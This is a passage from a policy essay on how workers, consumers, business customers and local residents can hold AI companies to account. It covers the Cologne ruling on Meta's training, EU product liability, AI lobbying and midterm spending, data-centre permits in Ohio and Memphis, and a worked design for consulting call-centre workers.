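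Lawyers disagree about the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2025) considers it convincing. Pesch (2025), a professor of data-protection law, calls the reasoning "fundamentally flawed" in *AI hot mess*. She objects that the court relied on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them from the association's side, told her that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly breach the Digital Markets Act, and that Meta refused the court's suggestion to wait two or three months. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, and the judgment describes the Hamburg regulator, which also spoke at the hearing, as agreeing with the court on several points. But eleven days from application to ruling was very little time for a case about how language models retain personal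 data.

French works councils have obtained interim suspensions more easily because a judge can quickly establish whether an employer consulted its council. The judges in Cologne had to weigh the interests of millions of users against Meta's, and Meta held most of the technical evidence.

Meta began training on 27 May. The Hamburg regulator had announced an urgent procedure to stop it in Germany, but dropped the plan that day to keep the European position consistent. German law allows no appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim cases, and noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stressed that a final decision would require full proceedings. Such proceedings take years, and by then Meta will have trained its models on the posts.

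A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again at the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June. In August the court dismissed the application without deciding whether the training was lawful. It found that the matter was not urgent because SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long to act. Pesch replies that SOMI was challenging training that had already begun, and that important details came out only at the Cologne hearing, including that the posts would train Llama, Meta's general-purpose model. If other courts follow this ruling, organisations will have to sue within weeks of an announcement, before they know exactly what the company will do.

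### Injuries caused by software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives consumers a claim against companies with which they have no contract. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective model causes a product to injure someone, that person can sue the model's developer as well as the company that built the product, without having to prove that either was careless.

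She does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's servers. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect, unless the company proves otherwise, in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
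- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

Unless the company proves otherwise, the court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. This rule could matter most for language models, since even their developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

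The directive may not cover every harmful answer, however, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's bad medical advice. An injured user would reply that the newspaper only printed the column, whereas the chatbot's software produced the answer. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

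The directive also covers only some kinds of loss. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. They can't claim for purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination, and companies can't claim under it at all. It would help the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot, but not the 5 million users who each lost €20 or an applicant unfairly rejected by software.

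### What developers can learn from business customers

Business customers have lawyers and larger sums at stake, so they are less likely than consumers to find a claim too small to pursue. They have more reason to worry about what a developer can learn from their use of its models. A software company's staff may show a model their unpublished code, and a law firm's staff may show it how they prepare a case. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) warn that developers could use such information to enter their customers' markets.

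Dinneen and Vagle don't claim to know that any developer does this. The main developers promise not to train on business customers' content, and much professional skill may never appear in a prompt. But a developer that needs new markets to justify its valuation has a strong incentive to do it, and Dinneen and Vagle find gaps in the promises. OpenAI's agreement covers "input" and "output", but it is unclear whether that includes patterns of use or summaries that a model makes from many conversations. Anthropic promises not to "train models" on customers' content, which may leave it free to use the content to design tests. Dinneen and Vagle recommend contracts that list what a developer may do with the data and forbid everything else.

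Better contract wording helps customers only if they can obtain it and detect a breach. Developers usually keep the right to change their terms, and only they know what went into a model. Dinneen and Vagle point out that customers who insist that Anthropic retain none of their data can't use its Fable 5 model. Anthropic says it retains the data for safety work and doesn't train on it. That may well be true, but the example shows that a developer with a better model can set conditions that customers would refuse from a supplier with close rivals.

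The law offers customers little more. A company suing over a trade secret must identify a specific secret, but its records may be valuable mainly for the thousands of ordinary details they reveal together. Under American antitrust law, a developer can usually demand data as a condition of access while it is only a supplier. Once it enters the customer's market, courts will tend to welcome it as a new competitor, and consumers may benefit from lower prices.

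Dinneen and Vagle suggest borrowing a rule from American telecommunications law, which forbids a phone company to use what it learns from carrying customers' calls to market its other services without the customers' consent. They would also let customers compare the data terms they have negotiated without risking an antitrust case. Developers have given a customer better protection after learning that the customer knew about others' terms. This modest information right could therefore improve many contracts, and it would give customers little opportunity to fix prices because they would share only data terms.

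Article 89 of the AI Act gives business customers that build AI systems on a general-purpose model the right to complain to the European Commission's AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. For example, a start-up that makes recruitment software could report that a developer had withheld documentation the start-up needs to understand the model's limits. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

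Unlike the super-complaint, Article 89 sets no deadline for an answer. It also doesn't oblige the Commission to open a case. A hospital that merely uses a chatbot can't complain under Article 89, because it hasn't built a system. The start-up may also hesitate to complain, because it would be accusing a supplier it needs every day. The Act has no specific rule to stop the developer from responding with worse terms at the next renewal.

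### When customers can leave

A consumer can cancel a chatbot subscription in minutes and try a rival the same day, without proving a breach or waiting for a regulator. If many do, the developer loses revenue immediately, so it has a reason to treat customers well even if they never complain.

Leaving is harder for a company. A firm might pay €1 million a year for the best model and value it at €400,000 a year more than the next best, which has the same price. Moving its data, rewriting its software and retraining its staff would cost €600,000, or €200,000 a year over three years. The developer could then raise its price by almost €600,000 a year before the firm would gain by leaving.

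The EU's Data Act reduces the cost of switching. Since September 2025 it has given customers of cloud services a right to switch provider with at most two months' notice and take their data with them, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for the switch. The Act probably covers many AI services that run in the cloud. The firm would still have to retrain its staff, and the Act doesn't entitle it to a copy of the developer's model. Even if the Act removed all €600,000 of switching costs, the developer could still charge €400,000 a year extra for its better model until a rival offered an equally good one.

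Customers' threat to leave is also weak when a developer has more demand than computing capacity, as Galbraith's exception for strong demand implies. Leaving can weaken complaints too, because the first customers to go may be those who would have complained most effectively. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) with the example of parents who move their children out of a failing state school and no longer press for it to improve.

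Where customers have close alternatives, being able to leave is probably a stronger check on prices and quality than any right to complain. Leaving does much less about conduct that customers can't see or undo. A Perplexity user who cancels can't recover a conversation that Meta already has, and a business may never learn that a developer used its data. Someone in a friend's Instagram photograph may have no account to close. All three need a regulator or an organisation that can demand evidence and sue for them.

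Changing supplier also doesn't help customers if all the leading suppliers do the same thing. In a proposed class action, four subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). In November 2026 four non-profits sued the same companies and Meta to stop them developing advanced AI systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks" (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). The suit alleges risks to public health and computer systems (Australasian Lawyer, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, 2026), which people would face whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

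The two suits are less opposed than they look. The subscribers accept that AI development should slow down for safety but object to powerful companies settling the matter privately among themselves.

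## Rights to take part in public decisions

Legislatures, regulators and town councils also decide what AI companies may do. They write the rules on training data and dismissals, set electricity prices, and grant or refuse permission for data centres. Affected parties can influence these decisions by voting, lobbying or funding campaigns, and some laws give them a formal right to be heard. The companies can use the same channels, usually with more money.

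### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the American watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the three companies' filings and gets only $5.79 million. It attributes the difference to accounting methods, which make the companies hard to compare but don't obviously explain why a total exceeds its parts. By either count, Meta alone spent a similar amount, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

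Some of this lobbying directly concerns the affected parties. According to Infobae, Anthropic's filing lists a bill that would shift electricity costs from households to data-centre companies. OpenAI discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which would help companies facing a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. The subjects listed in a filing don't show which side a company took.

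Election spending is much larger and goes mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks focus on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

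Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave money to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's condition may matter less than it seems, since money for a group's other work can free up donations for campaigning.

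The table compares these sums with the spending of the two national teachers' unions, the National Education Association (NEA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). The election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The union figures come from Townhall's *Teachers Are Paying for November Whether They Like It or Not* (2026), a hostile opinion column that cites the unions' federal disclosures.

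| Spender | Amount | Purpose and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | About $7.5 million | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | POGO |
| Meta | $5.9 million | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Gold |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 2026 elections | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 2026 elections | NDTV Profit |
| NEA | $51.7 million | Politics and lobbying, one year | Townhall |
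| AFT | $37 million | Politics and lobbying, year to June 2026 | Townhall |

A tracker cited by Stan counts just $79 million from AI super PACs, but it covers only races for Congress. Truthout's *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle* gives the total for outside groups of all kinds as of 5 October, and even the higher figures for AI super PACs are modest by comparison.

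The two networks account for only part of the industry's political money. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, spent more than $445 million by NDTV Profit's count, though his political interests extend well beyond AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimates that companies spent about $737 million on the elections, including $391 million from crypto, online betting and Big Tech companies (Orlando Advocate, *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms*).

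### What the money achieved

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

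Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan). According to NDTV Profit, the race angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The employees had no formal say over his politics, but he had reason to listen to them because they are hard to replace.

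In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Miller and colleagues report that Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Democrats did well across the country, so some of these candidates would probably have lost however much their backers spent. But the results do show that heavy spending wasn't enough to win these races when voters had other reasons to be angry.

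Spending can work without winning elections, in ways that can't be seen in the results. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill. Companies that want no new federal law also have an easier task than their opponents, who must get a bill through both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. But Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters more than AI money. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

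The rivalry between the networks provides some check. Public First's $63 million contradicts one campaigner's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But both networks are enthusiastic about AI and depend largely on technology money. They disagree mainly about safeguards, and there is no reason to expect either to fight for a union's right to bargain over software. Where developers share an interest, such as free use of training data, affected parties would need their own organisations.

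### Unions and consumer groups

Unions can match the AI networks' spending. The two teachers' unions together spent nearly $89 million on politics and lobbying in a year. *Union Spending December 2025* (2025), by the Commonwealth Foundation, a group critical of unions, counts more than $915 million in spending by four public-sector unions over the 2023–24 election cycle, though that total includes a broad category of "ideological causes". Most of this money goes to issues such as school funding and pensions, whereas an AI super PAC can spend everything on one issue.

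Unions are also strongest in sectors that frontier developers affect less directly. About a third of American public employees belonged to a union in 2025, a far higher share than in the private sector, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026). Consumer groups have less to spend on campaigns. Many are charities, and American law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits how much they can lobby.

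Union members can be worth more than money in an election because they will knock on a colleague's door, and a super PAC that can pay for advertisements has no members to do that. The AFL-CIO says it reached more than 16 million union voters in 2026, and that members made up 15 per cent of the electorate, up from 11 per cent in 2024 (Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026)). These are the federation's own figures, and it has an interest in claiming credit.

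### Organisation as an alternative to spending limits

Andrias and Sachs base their case for mass-membership organisations on the difference between limiting donors' spending and building influence to counter it. American courts treat much political spending as protected speech, most famously in *Citizens United* (2010), so strict limits might require a constitutional amendment or a different Supreme Court. Donors can also find ways around limits. A strong membership organisation counters donors' influence without restricting their spending. Sachs argued in earlier work that this approach is harder to circumvent, though in their joint article he and Andrias present organising as a supplement to spending and lobbying rules.

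They rely partly on the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that when rich and poor Americans disagree, policy is unrelated to what the poor want. Policy responds more to people without wealth when they belong to large, politically active associations. That might mean organising gives people influence, but influential people may also find it easier to organise.

American "right-to-work" laws offer a better test. They let employees pay nothing to a union that must still represent them, which tends to reduce union membership and income. In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring counties between 1980 and 2016 across state borders where only one state had such a law. They estimate that the laws cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points and turnout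 by 2 to 3 points. In a two-party race, a 3.5-point loss would turn a county's 51.5 to 48.5 Democratic majority into a 52 to 48 Republican one.

They also found that Democrats got less money from unions and that fewer working-class people won office. These results fit the idea that unions turn members' numbers into political influence.

Adjacent counties usually have similar economies, so the comparison rules out many other explanations, but not all of them, because a legislature hostile to unions may change other policies at the same time. The study also measures the effects of weakening established unions, and a new right for creators or chatbot users wouldn't necessarily produce an organisation as strong as those unions were. A higher Democratic vote also doesn't prove that ordinary members have more influence. The AFL-CIO says union households favoured Democrats by 21 points in 2026,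 so roughly two in five of their votes went to other candidates. Townhall reports that 97 per cent of donations from NEA-affiliated committees since 1990 went to Democrats and liberal groups. An organisation can spend its members' pooled money promoting views that many of them reject.

### The circularity problem

People who lack political power would need it to pass laws that help them organise. In *The Chicken-and-Egg of Law and Organizing*, Sachs and Andrias (2024) propose three ways to solve this problem: disruption, switching jurisdictions, and switching branches of government.

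Large strikes in the American cities of Toledo, Minneapolis and San Francisco in 1934 preceded the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, although historians disagree about how much they contributed to it. The workers went on strike before they had strong legal protection, and legislators had a reason to prefer regulated bargaining to more disorder.

A group can change jurisdiction by turning to a state or city where it already has allies. California's unions won SB 947, though legislators narrowed the bill, at a time when Congress had passed no comparable law. A group can also go to court when the legislature won't help, as authors did when they sued Anthropic under existing copyright law.

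These routes work best for people who already have some power. Screenwriters can stop a production, and authors with registered copyrights can threaten large damages. Data labellers in Nairobi can disrupt much less, and a court can't give them a bargaining right that no law contains. Moving to another jurisdiction also fails if a higher authority can cancel what a group wins there. Leading the Future's national rulebook, for example, would override many state laws.

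### Paid advocates in regulatory hearings

A less demanding right gives affected parties a place in an existing procedure. When an electric utility asks to raise its prices, each household has only a few dollars a month at stake, so it has little reason to hire an expert. Many American states therefore fund an office to represent households. In a 2014 study, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators tended to allow electric utilities lower returns in states with such an office. However, states that create one may also be stricter with utilities for other reasons.

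Ohio's consumer advocate has already taken part in a decision about data centres. The utility AEP Ohio faced requests for far more electricity than its network could carry, and households risked paying for new lines if some of the data centres never opened. The utility, the regulator's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel supported stricter terms than those backed by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In July 2025 the regulator adopted the stricter terms. Large new data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio later reported that requests had fallen by more than half, which suggests that many had been speculative.

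The advocate had no veto, but it had standing to join a settlement and staff who could read the utility's forecasts. Its interests also happened to match the utility's, and households might have done worse if AEP Ohio had sided with the technology companies.

California pays independent groups to do similar work. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, consumers can challenge an insurer's proposed prices and recover reasonable costs if they make a substantial contribution. If a consumer asks for a hearing on a home or car insurance increase above 7 per cent, the regulator must hold one. This right affected insurers' conduct, but many of their requests were for 6.9 per cent, as they aimed for the highest increase that would stay below the threshold.

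### Bank mergers and the Community Reinvestment Act

The US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires federal regulators to assess whether banks help meet the credit needs of the places where they take deposits, including poorer neighbourhoods. It doesn't entitle anyone to a loan. Its leverage comes from merger reviews, in which regulators must consider a bank's record and local groups can comment on the application.

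Regulators rarely refuse a merger on these grounds, but a contested application can take longer and merging banks want a quick answer, so groups can offer support in exchange for commitments. When BB&T and SunTrust merged to form Truist, the new bank promised $60 billion in lending and investment for poorer communities over three years, after negotiating with the National Community Reinvestment Coalition. Some of that lending would have happened anyway, so the coalition won less than the full $60 billion.

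Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found cleaner evidence of an effect. In 2014 an administrative change made some Philadelphia neighbourhoods ineligible under the Act. In those neighbourhoods, home-purchase lending by banks covered by the Act fell by more than 10 per cent. Other lenders replaced about half of the lost loans, often with more expensive ones.

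A legislature could require a similar review before a data centre gets permission to connect to the grid. A developer in a hurry to train its next model would have even more reason to settle than a merging bank. However, the Act covers banks but not independent mortgage companies, which now make a large share of American home loans. A duty on the companies that own data centres could likewise miss a developer that rents them.

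### Environmental rights under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in most European countries the right to request environmental information from public authorities, take part in decisions on certain projects, and ask a court to review a refused request or an unlawful decision. They don't need to own land near a project to request information about it. The United States isn't a party, though some American laws provide similar rights.

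Court review can make the other two rights effective. After the campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan sued, the British government conceded in January 2026 that it had wrongly approved a large data centre at Iver, near London, without a full environmental assessment. The convention says such cases must not be prohibitively expensive. Courts in England and Wales normally limit what a losing individual must pay the other side to £5,000, but a chatbot user who sues over an overcharge has no similar protection.

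The right to information may not give neighbours of a data centre the figures they often want, on its electricity and water consumption. Authorities may withhold commercial secrets, but not information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. Exhaust from a backup generator is clearly an emission, but electricity and water consumption are harder to classify as emissions. EU rules require larger data centres to report their consumption, but keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

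### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI, now known as SpaceXAI, would build a data centre in a disused factory in the south-west of the city. The site is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI installed gas turbines and ran them without air permits. The county health department considered temporary turbines exempt for up to a year, so residents had no permit application to comment on while the turbines were running.

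In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, which began a formal procedure. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, published thermal images that appeared to show 33 turbines operating. Hundreds of people attended a public hearing that month. In June the civil-rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce its rules.

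The health department granted the permit on 2 July 2025. The permit limited xAI to 15 turbines until January 2027, required pollution controls on them by September 2025, and set emission limits. Separately, the city council decided to spend a quarter of its property-tax revenue from the site on neighbourhoods within five miles. That money comes from the city's share, so xAI pays nothing extra.

The permit gave residents enforceable limits, though it is hard to say how much the hearing contributed. xAI had said it would remove other turbines as the grid connection improved, and the threat of a lawsuit probably gave the department a reason to write the limits carefully. But residents couldn't refuse the project, and the turbines had already run for about a year. Unlike a French works council, people in Boxtown had no quick way to get the project suspended, so delay hurt them more than it hurt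 xAI.

The company soon placed more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators again allowed temporary turbines to run without a permit. A Tennessee permit doesn't apply there, even though the two places share the same air.

Communities have more leverage when they vote before construction. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. A town that wants the tax revenue could also demand a better offer by credibly threatening to refuse.

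### Delay and capture

Apple announced an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, in 2015. The planning authority approved it in 2016, and two residents challenged the approval in court. They lost in the High Court in 2017, but Apple abandoned the project in 2018 while they were still trying to appeal. Two people had effectively stopped a project that many of their neighbours wanted. Delaying a project can help a group win better terms, but it can also end the project, along with the benefits the group hoped to share.

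Participation also tends to favour people with time and confidence. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners, and that most opposed new housing. If data-centre hearings attract a similar crowd, wealthy suburbs may keep data centres out, leaving them to be built in poorer ones. Paying for an advocate or surveying a random sample of residents would help a council learn what people who don't attend think.

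The organisations may acquire interests of their own. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, some banks promised grants to groups that could otherwise have opposed their mergers. Critics called this extortion, but a group that needs the next grant might also settle for too little. In 1999 Congress required banks and groups to disclose many of these agreements. Disclosure is a sensible precaution for benefits agreements with data centres too, because residents need to read a deal to judge it.

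The government that funds a public advocate can cut its budget or appoint a director who won't challenge the utility. California's system of repaying independent groups reduces that risk, but it also gives them a financial reason to intervene. Insurers complain that groups prolong disputes to earn fees, while the groups reply that they are paid only when they contribute to the result. The regulator can refuse excessive claims, but this gives it control over the income of groups that criticise it.

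### Laws that override local and state rules

Governments have a reason to limit local vetoes. If every town refuses a data centre, all of them may lose a service that most residents want, and if only well-organised towns refuse, the data centres will be built in places like Boxtown. England now lets developers of large data centres ask for a national decision instead of a local council's. A national authority can weigh regional electricity supplies and housing better than a council can. But it is also further from the people who will live beside the building, and easier for a large company to lobby than dozens of councils.

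American companies make a similar case against state AI laws, arguing that complying with fifty different sets of rules is expensive, especially for small firms. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even politicians friendly to the industry may not want to lose their own powers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed, NDTV Profit reports.

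A national law can leave these powers in place by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as federal law does for wages. Groups could then win stronger rights in sympathetic states. A national law can also stop a company from avoiding a hearing by building across a state border. A federal rule against starting gas turbines before a public hearing would have given people in Boxtown and Southaven a say while xAI still needed their permission.

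## Designing rights that work

Residents of Boxtown got a hearing only after xAI's turbines had been running for months. Timing is one of eight choices that a legislature makes, knowingly or not, when it writes a right to information, consultation or bargaining. The legislature also decides who holds the right, whom it binds, what triggers it, which facts the company must supply, who pays for experts, how to resolve a deadlock and what the penalty is for a breach.

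### What each choice changes

Who holds a right matters because somebody has to use it. A works council can see patterns that a dismissed employee can't, and it will still exist next year. Defining the holder too narrowly can also exclude people who need the right. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat about one in five of their workers as self-employed, according to Human Rights Watch. The Platform Work Directive's presumption of employment should help them. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that a carefully drafted self-employment contract will carry little weight if the app in effect manages the person.

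An employer's legal duties can cover how it uses software, while a developer's can also cover the software's design and release date. If the law binds only one of them, that company can blame the other. Aloisi and De Stefano, writing in Social Europe, want employers to remain responsible for software they buy and vendors to be accountable for its flaws.

The trigger for consultation can be a technology or an effect. French law uses both. The Labour Code's list, as quoted by CMS, includes new technologies and, separately, measures likely to affect the size or structure of the workforce. Showing that software is new is easier than showing that it will eliminate jobs, but a technology trigger can also cover harmless products. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal suspended an employer's AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council, according to the law firm Flichy Grangé's *Consultation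 with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026).

British call centres show why it matters which facts workers are told. Researchers surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance had their voices constantly recorded, typically by software that also analyses sentiment. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* adds that the scores can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent. These workers would learn nothing new from a notice that software analyses their calls. They need to know what lowers a score and how to get a mistake corrected.

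Legislators can also weaken a right to information by restricting what people may use the information for. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes an analysis for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied proposed changes in EU privacy law to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that, under the changes, employers could more easily refuse requests from workers who wanted evidence for a dispute.

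A waiting period gives the holder of the right leverage over a company in a hurry, but it has to be long enough for an expert to study the system. A poor union may be unable to assess the documents it receives unless the company pays for the expert, but the union may not trust the result if the company also picks the expert. The rule for resolving deadlocks influences even talks that never reach one, because it determines what each side can expect if they don't agree.

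### What organisers need from the law

Even a well-drafted right may go unused if nobody organises to use it. Andrias and Sachs list six things that law can supply:

- *Framing.* A statute can name an injustice and who is responsible for it, and present organising as a legitimate response.
- *Resources.* These include money, members' contact details, information about the company and paid time off for representatives.
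- *Protected spaces.* People need somewhere to talk, in person or online, without the other side listening.
- *Removal of barriers.* The law can forbid retaliation and reduce practical obstacles such as lost pay.
- *Material gains.* A right to bargain, for example, lets an organisation win something its members will notice.
- *Protected means of contesting decisions.* Members can protest or strike without punishment.

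Organisers have used the framing of legal rights to recruit members. After Congress recognised a right to organise in 1933, the miners' leader John L. Lewis turned it into the slogan "The President wants you to join a union". Andrias and Sachs report that 1.5 million workers joined unions within five months, though they don't claim that law was the main cause of unions' growth. They also draw on the sociologist William Gamson, who warned against blaming either an abstraction, such as the market, or one individual. Few people get angry enough at "automation" to attend a meeting, and replacing a single call-centre manager would change little. A named developer or a group of large employers is a better target.

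Their main examples are relationships like the one between tenants and a landlord, where the opponent is easy to find. With AI, the employer may not control the decision that matters, and a finished model is hard to undo. Their list, combined with the experience of workers, authors and residents, suggests four conditions for an effective right: the affected people have an organisation able to use it, they receive usable facts before the decision, the right binds the company that decides, and that company loses something substantial if it refuses to compromise.

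The scores in the table are rough judgements.

| Case | Able to organise? | In time? | Binds the company that decides? | Costly to refuse? | In a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Ola drivers' data requests | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Reasons after the dismissal |
| California's SB 947 | No | No | Yes | No | A late notice to one employee |
| French works councils | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Delay without a veto |
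| German works councils | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | More say over monitoring than jobs |
| Hollywood's writers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Limits on AI scripts, talks about training |
| Politico's journalists | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Two products withdrawn, but late |
| YouTube Music contractors | Yes | No | Partly | No | Contract ended before the case |
| Canada's news law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Google paid and Meta left |
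| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Large payment, no say over training |
| Consumer group against Meta | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Eleven days to stop the training |
| Ohio's consumer advocate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stricter terms before connection |
| Residents of Boxtown | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Limits after a year of turbines |

Only Ohio's advocate meets all four conditions, and the electric utility sided with it. German works councils meet every condition except reaching the developer, and the authors in *Bartz* meet every condition except timing.

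### An invented duty to consult call-centre workers

Suppose a country has 200,000 call-centre workers at 300 employers, and a developer wants to sell an AI agent there that answers customers' calls. Suppose also that the law requires the developer to consult a council elected by the workers before it releases the agent, while each employer must still consult its own staff about how it uses the product.

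1. *Notice, day 1.* At least 120 days before release, the developer tells the council and a public labour authority what the agent does and when it plans to launch.
2. *Disclosure, by day 15.* The council's members and experts receive test results, the developer's sales forecast and a list of the staff data the agent collects. They must keep trade secrets confidential but may discuss the expected effects on jobs.
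3. *Expert review, days 15 to 60.* Testers try the agent at several call centres. The council chooses them, and the developer pays up to €400,000, or €2 per worker.
4. *Talks, days 60 to 100.* The two sides negotiate over the speed of the release, the monitoring of staff, transfers to a human and a contribution to retraining.
5. *Deadlock, days 100 to 120.* An independent panel can impose terms on those four subjects. It can't ban the agent.
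6. *Remedy.* If the developer releases the agent early, a court can suspend sales and take more than the profit the developer made.

The review takes place at real call centres because a demonstration may hide the work that an agent leaves to other people. A French court has already required similar testing. The press group Gisi planned to cut eight sub-editors' jobs, estimating that AI could do 70 per cent of their tasks. According to AFP's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*, the court at Créteil suspended the plan until the company had run full tests, because deploying the AI without a realistic trial posed a serious risk to employees' health.

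Testers would also need to study how people and software share the work. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, which sells customer-service AI. According to the report, AI alone resolves 9 per cent of support conversations, 76 per cent involve both AI and people, and human agents now get the harder calls. An employer that kept its old targets for calls per hour would make the agents' jobs worse even if it dismissed nobody.

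The forecast gives the council something specific to negotiate over. Suppose the agent could do the work of 40,000 people, and 30,000 call-centre workers leave their jobs each year for other reasons. If employers introduced it fully within six months, 15,000 people would leave anyway and employers would dismiss another 25,000. If employers took 16 months, ordinary departures could account for all 40,000, provided they occurred where jobs were being cut. The developer could agree to limit the number of licences it sells each month, though the statute would have to exempt that agreement from competition law. People looking for their first job would still find fewer openings.

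### Where the duty fails

If an AI developer is abroad, a country can forbid it to sell an agent to domestic employers without consultation, but those employers could then hire a foreign contractor that uses the same agent. The Philippines alone has 1.9 million outsourcing workers (Daily Tribune, *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved*, 2026). A workers' group there has threatened a national stoppage over AI, and wants multinationals and client companies to share liability when contractors violate workers' rights. Italian unions also want client companies to be jointly liable (Federica Meta, *Call center e AI, appello dei sindacati*, 2026).

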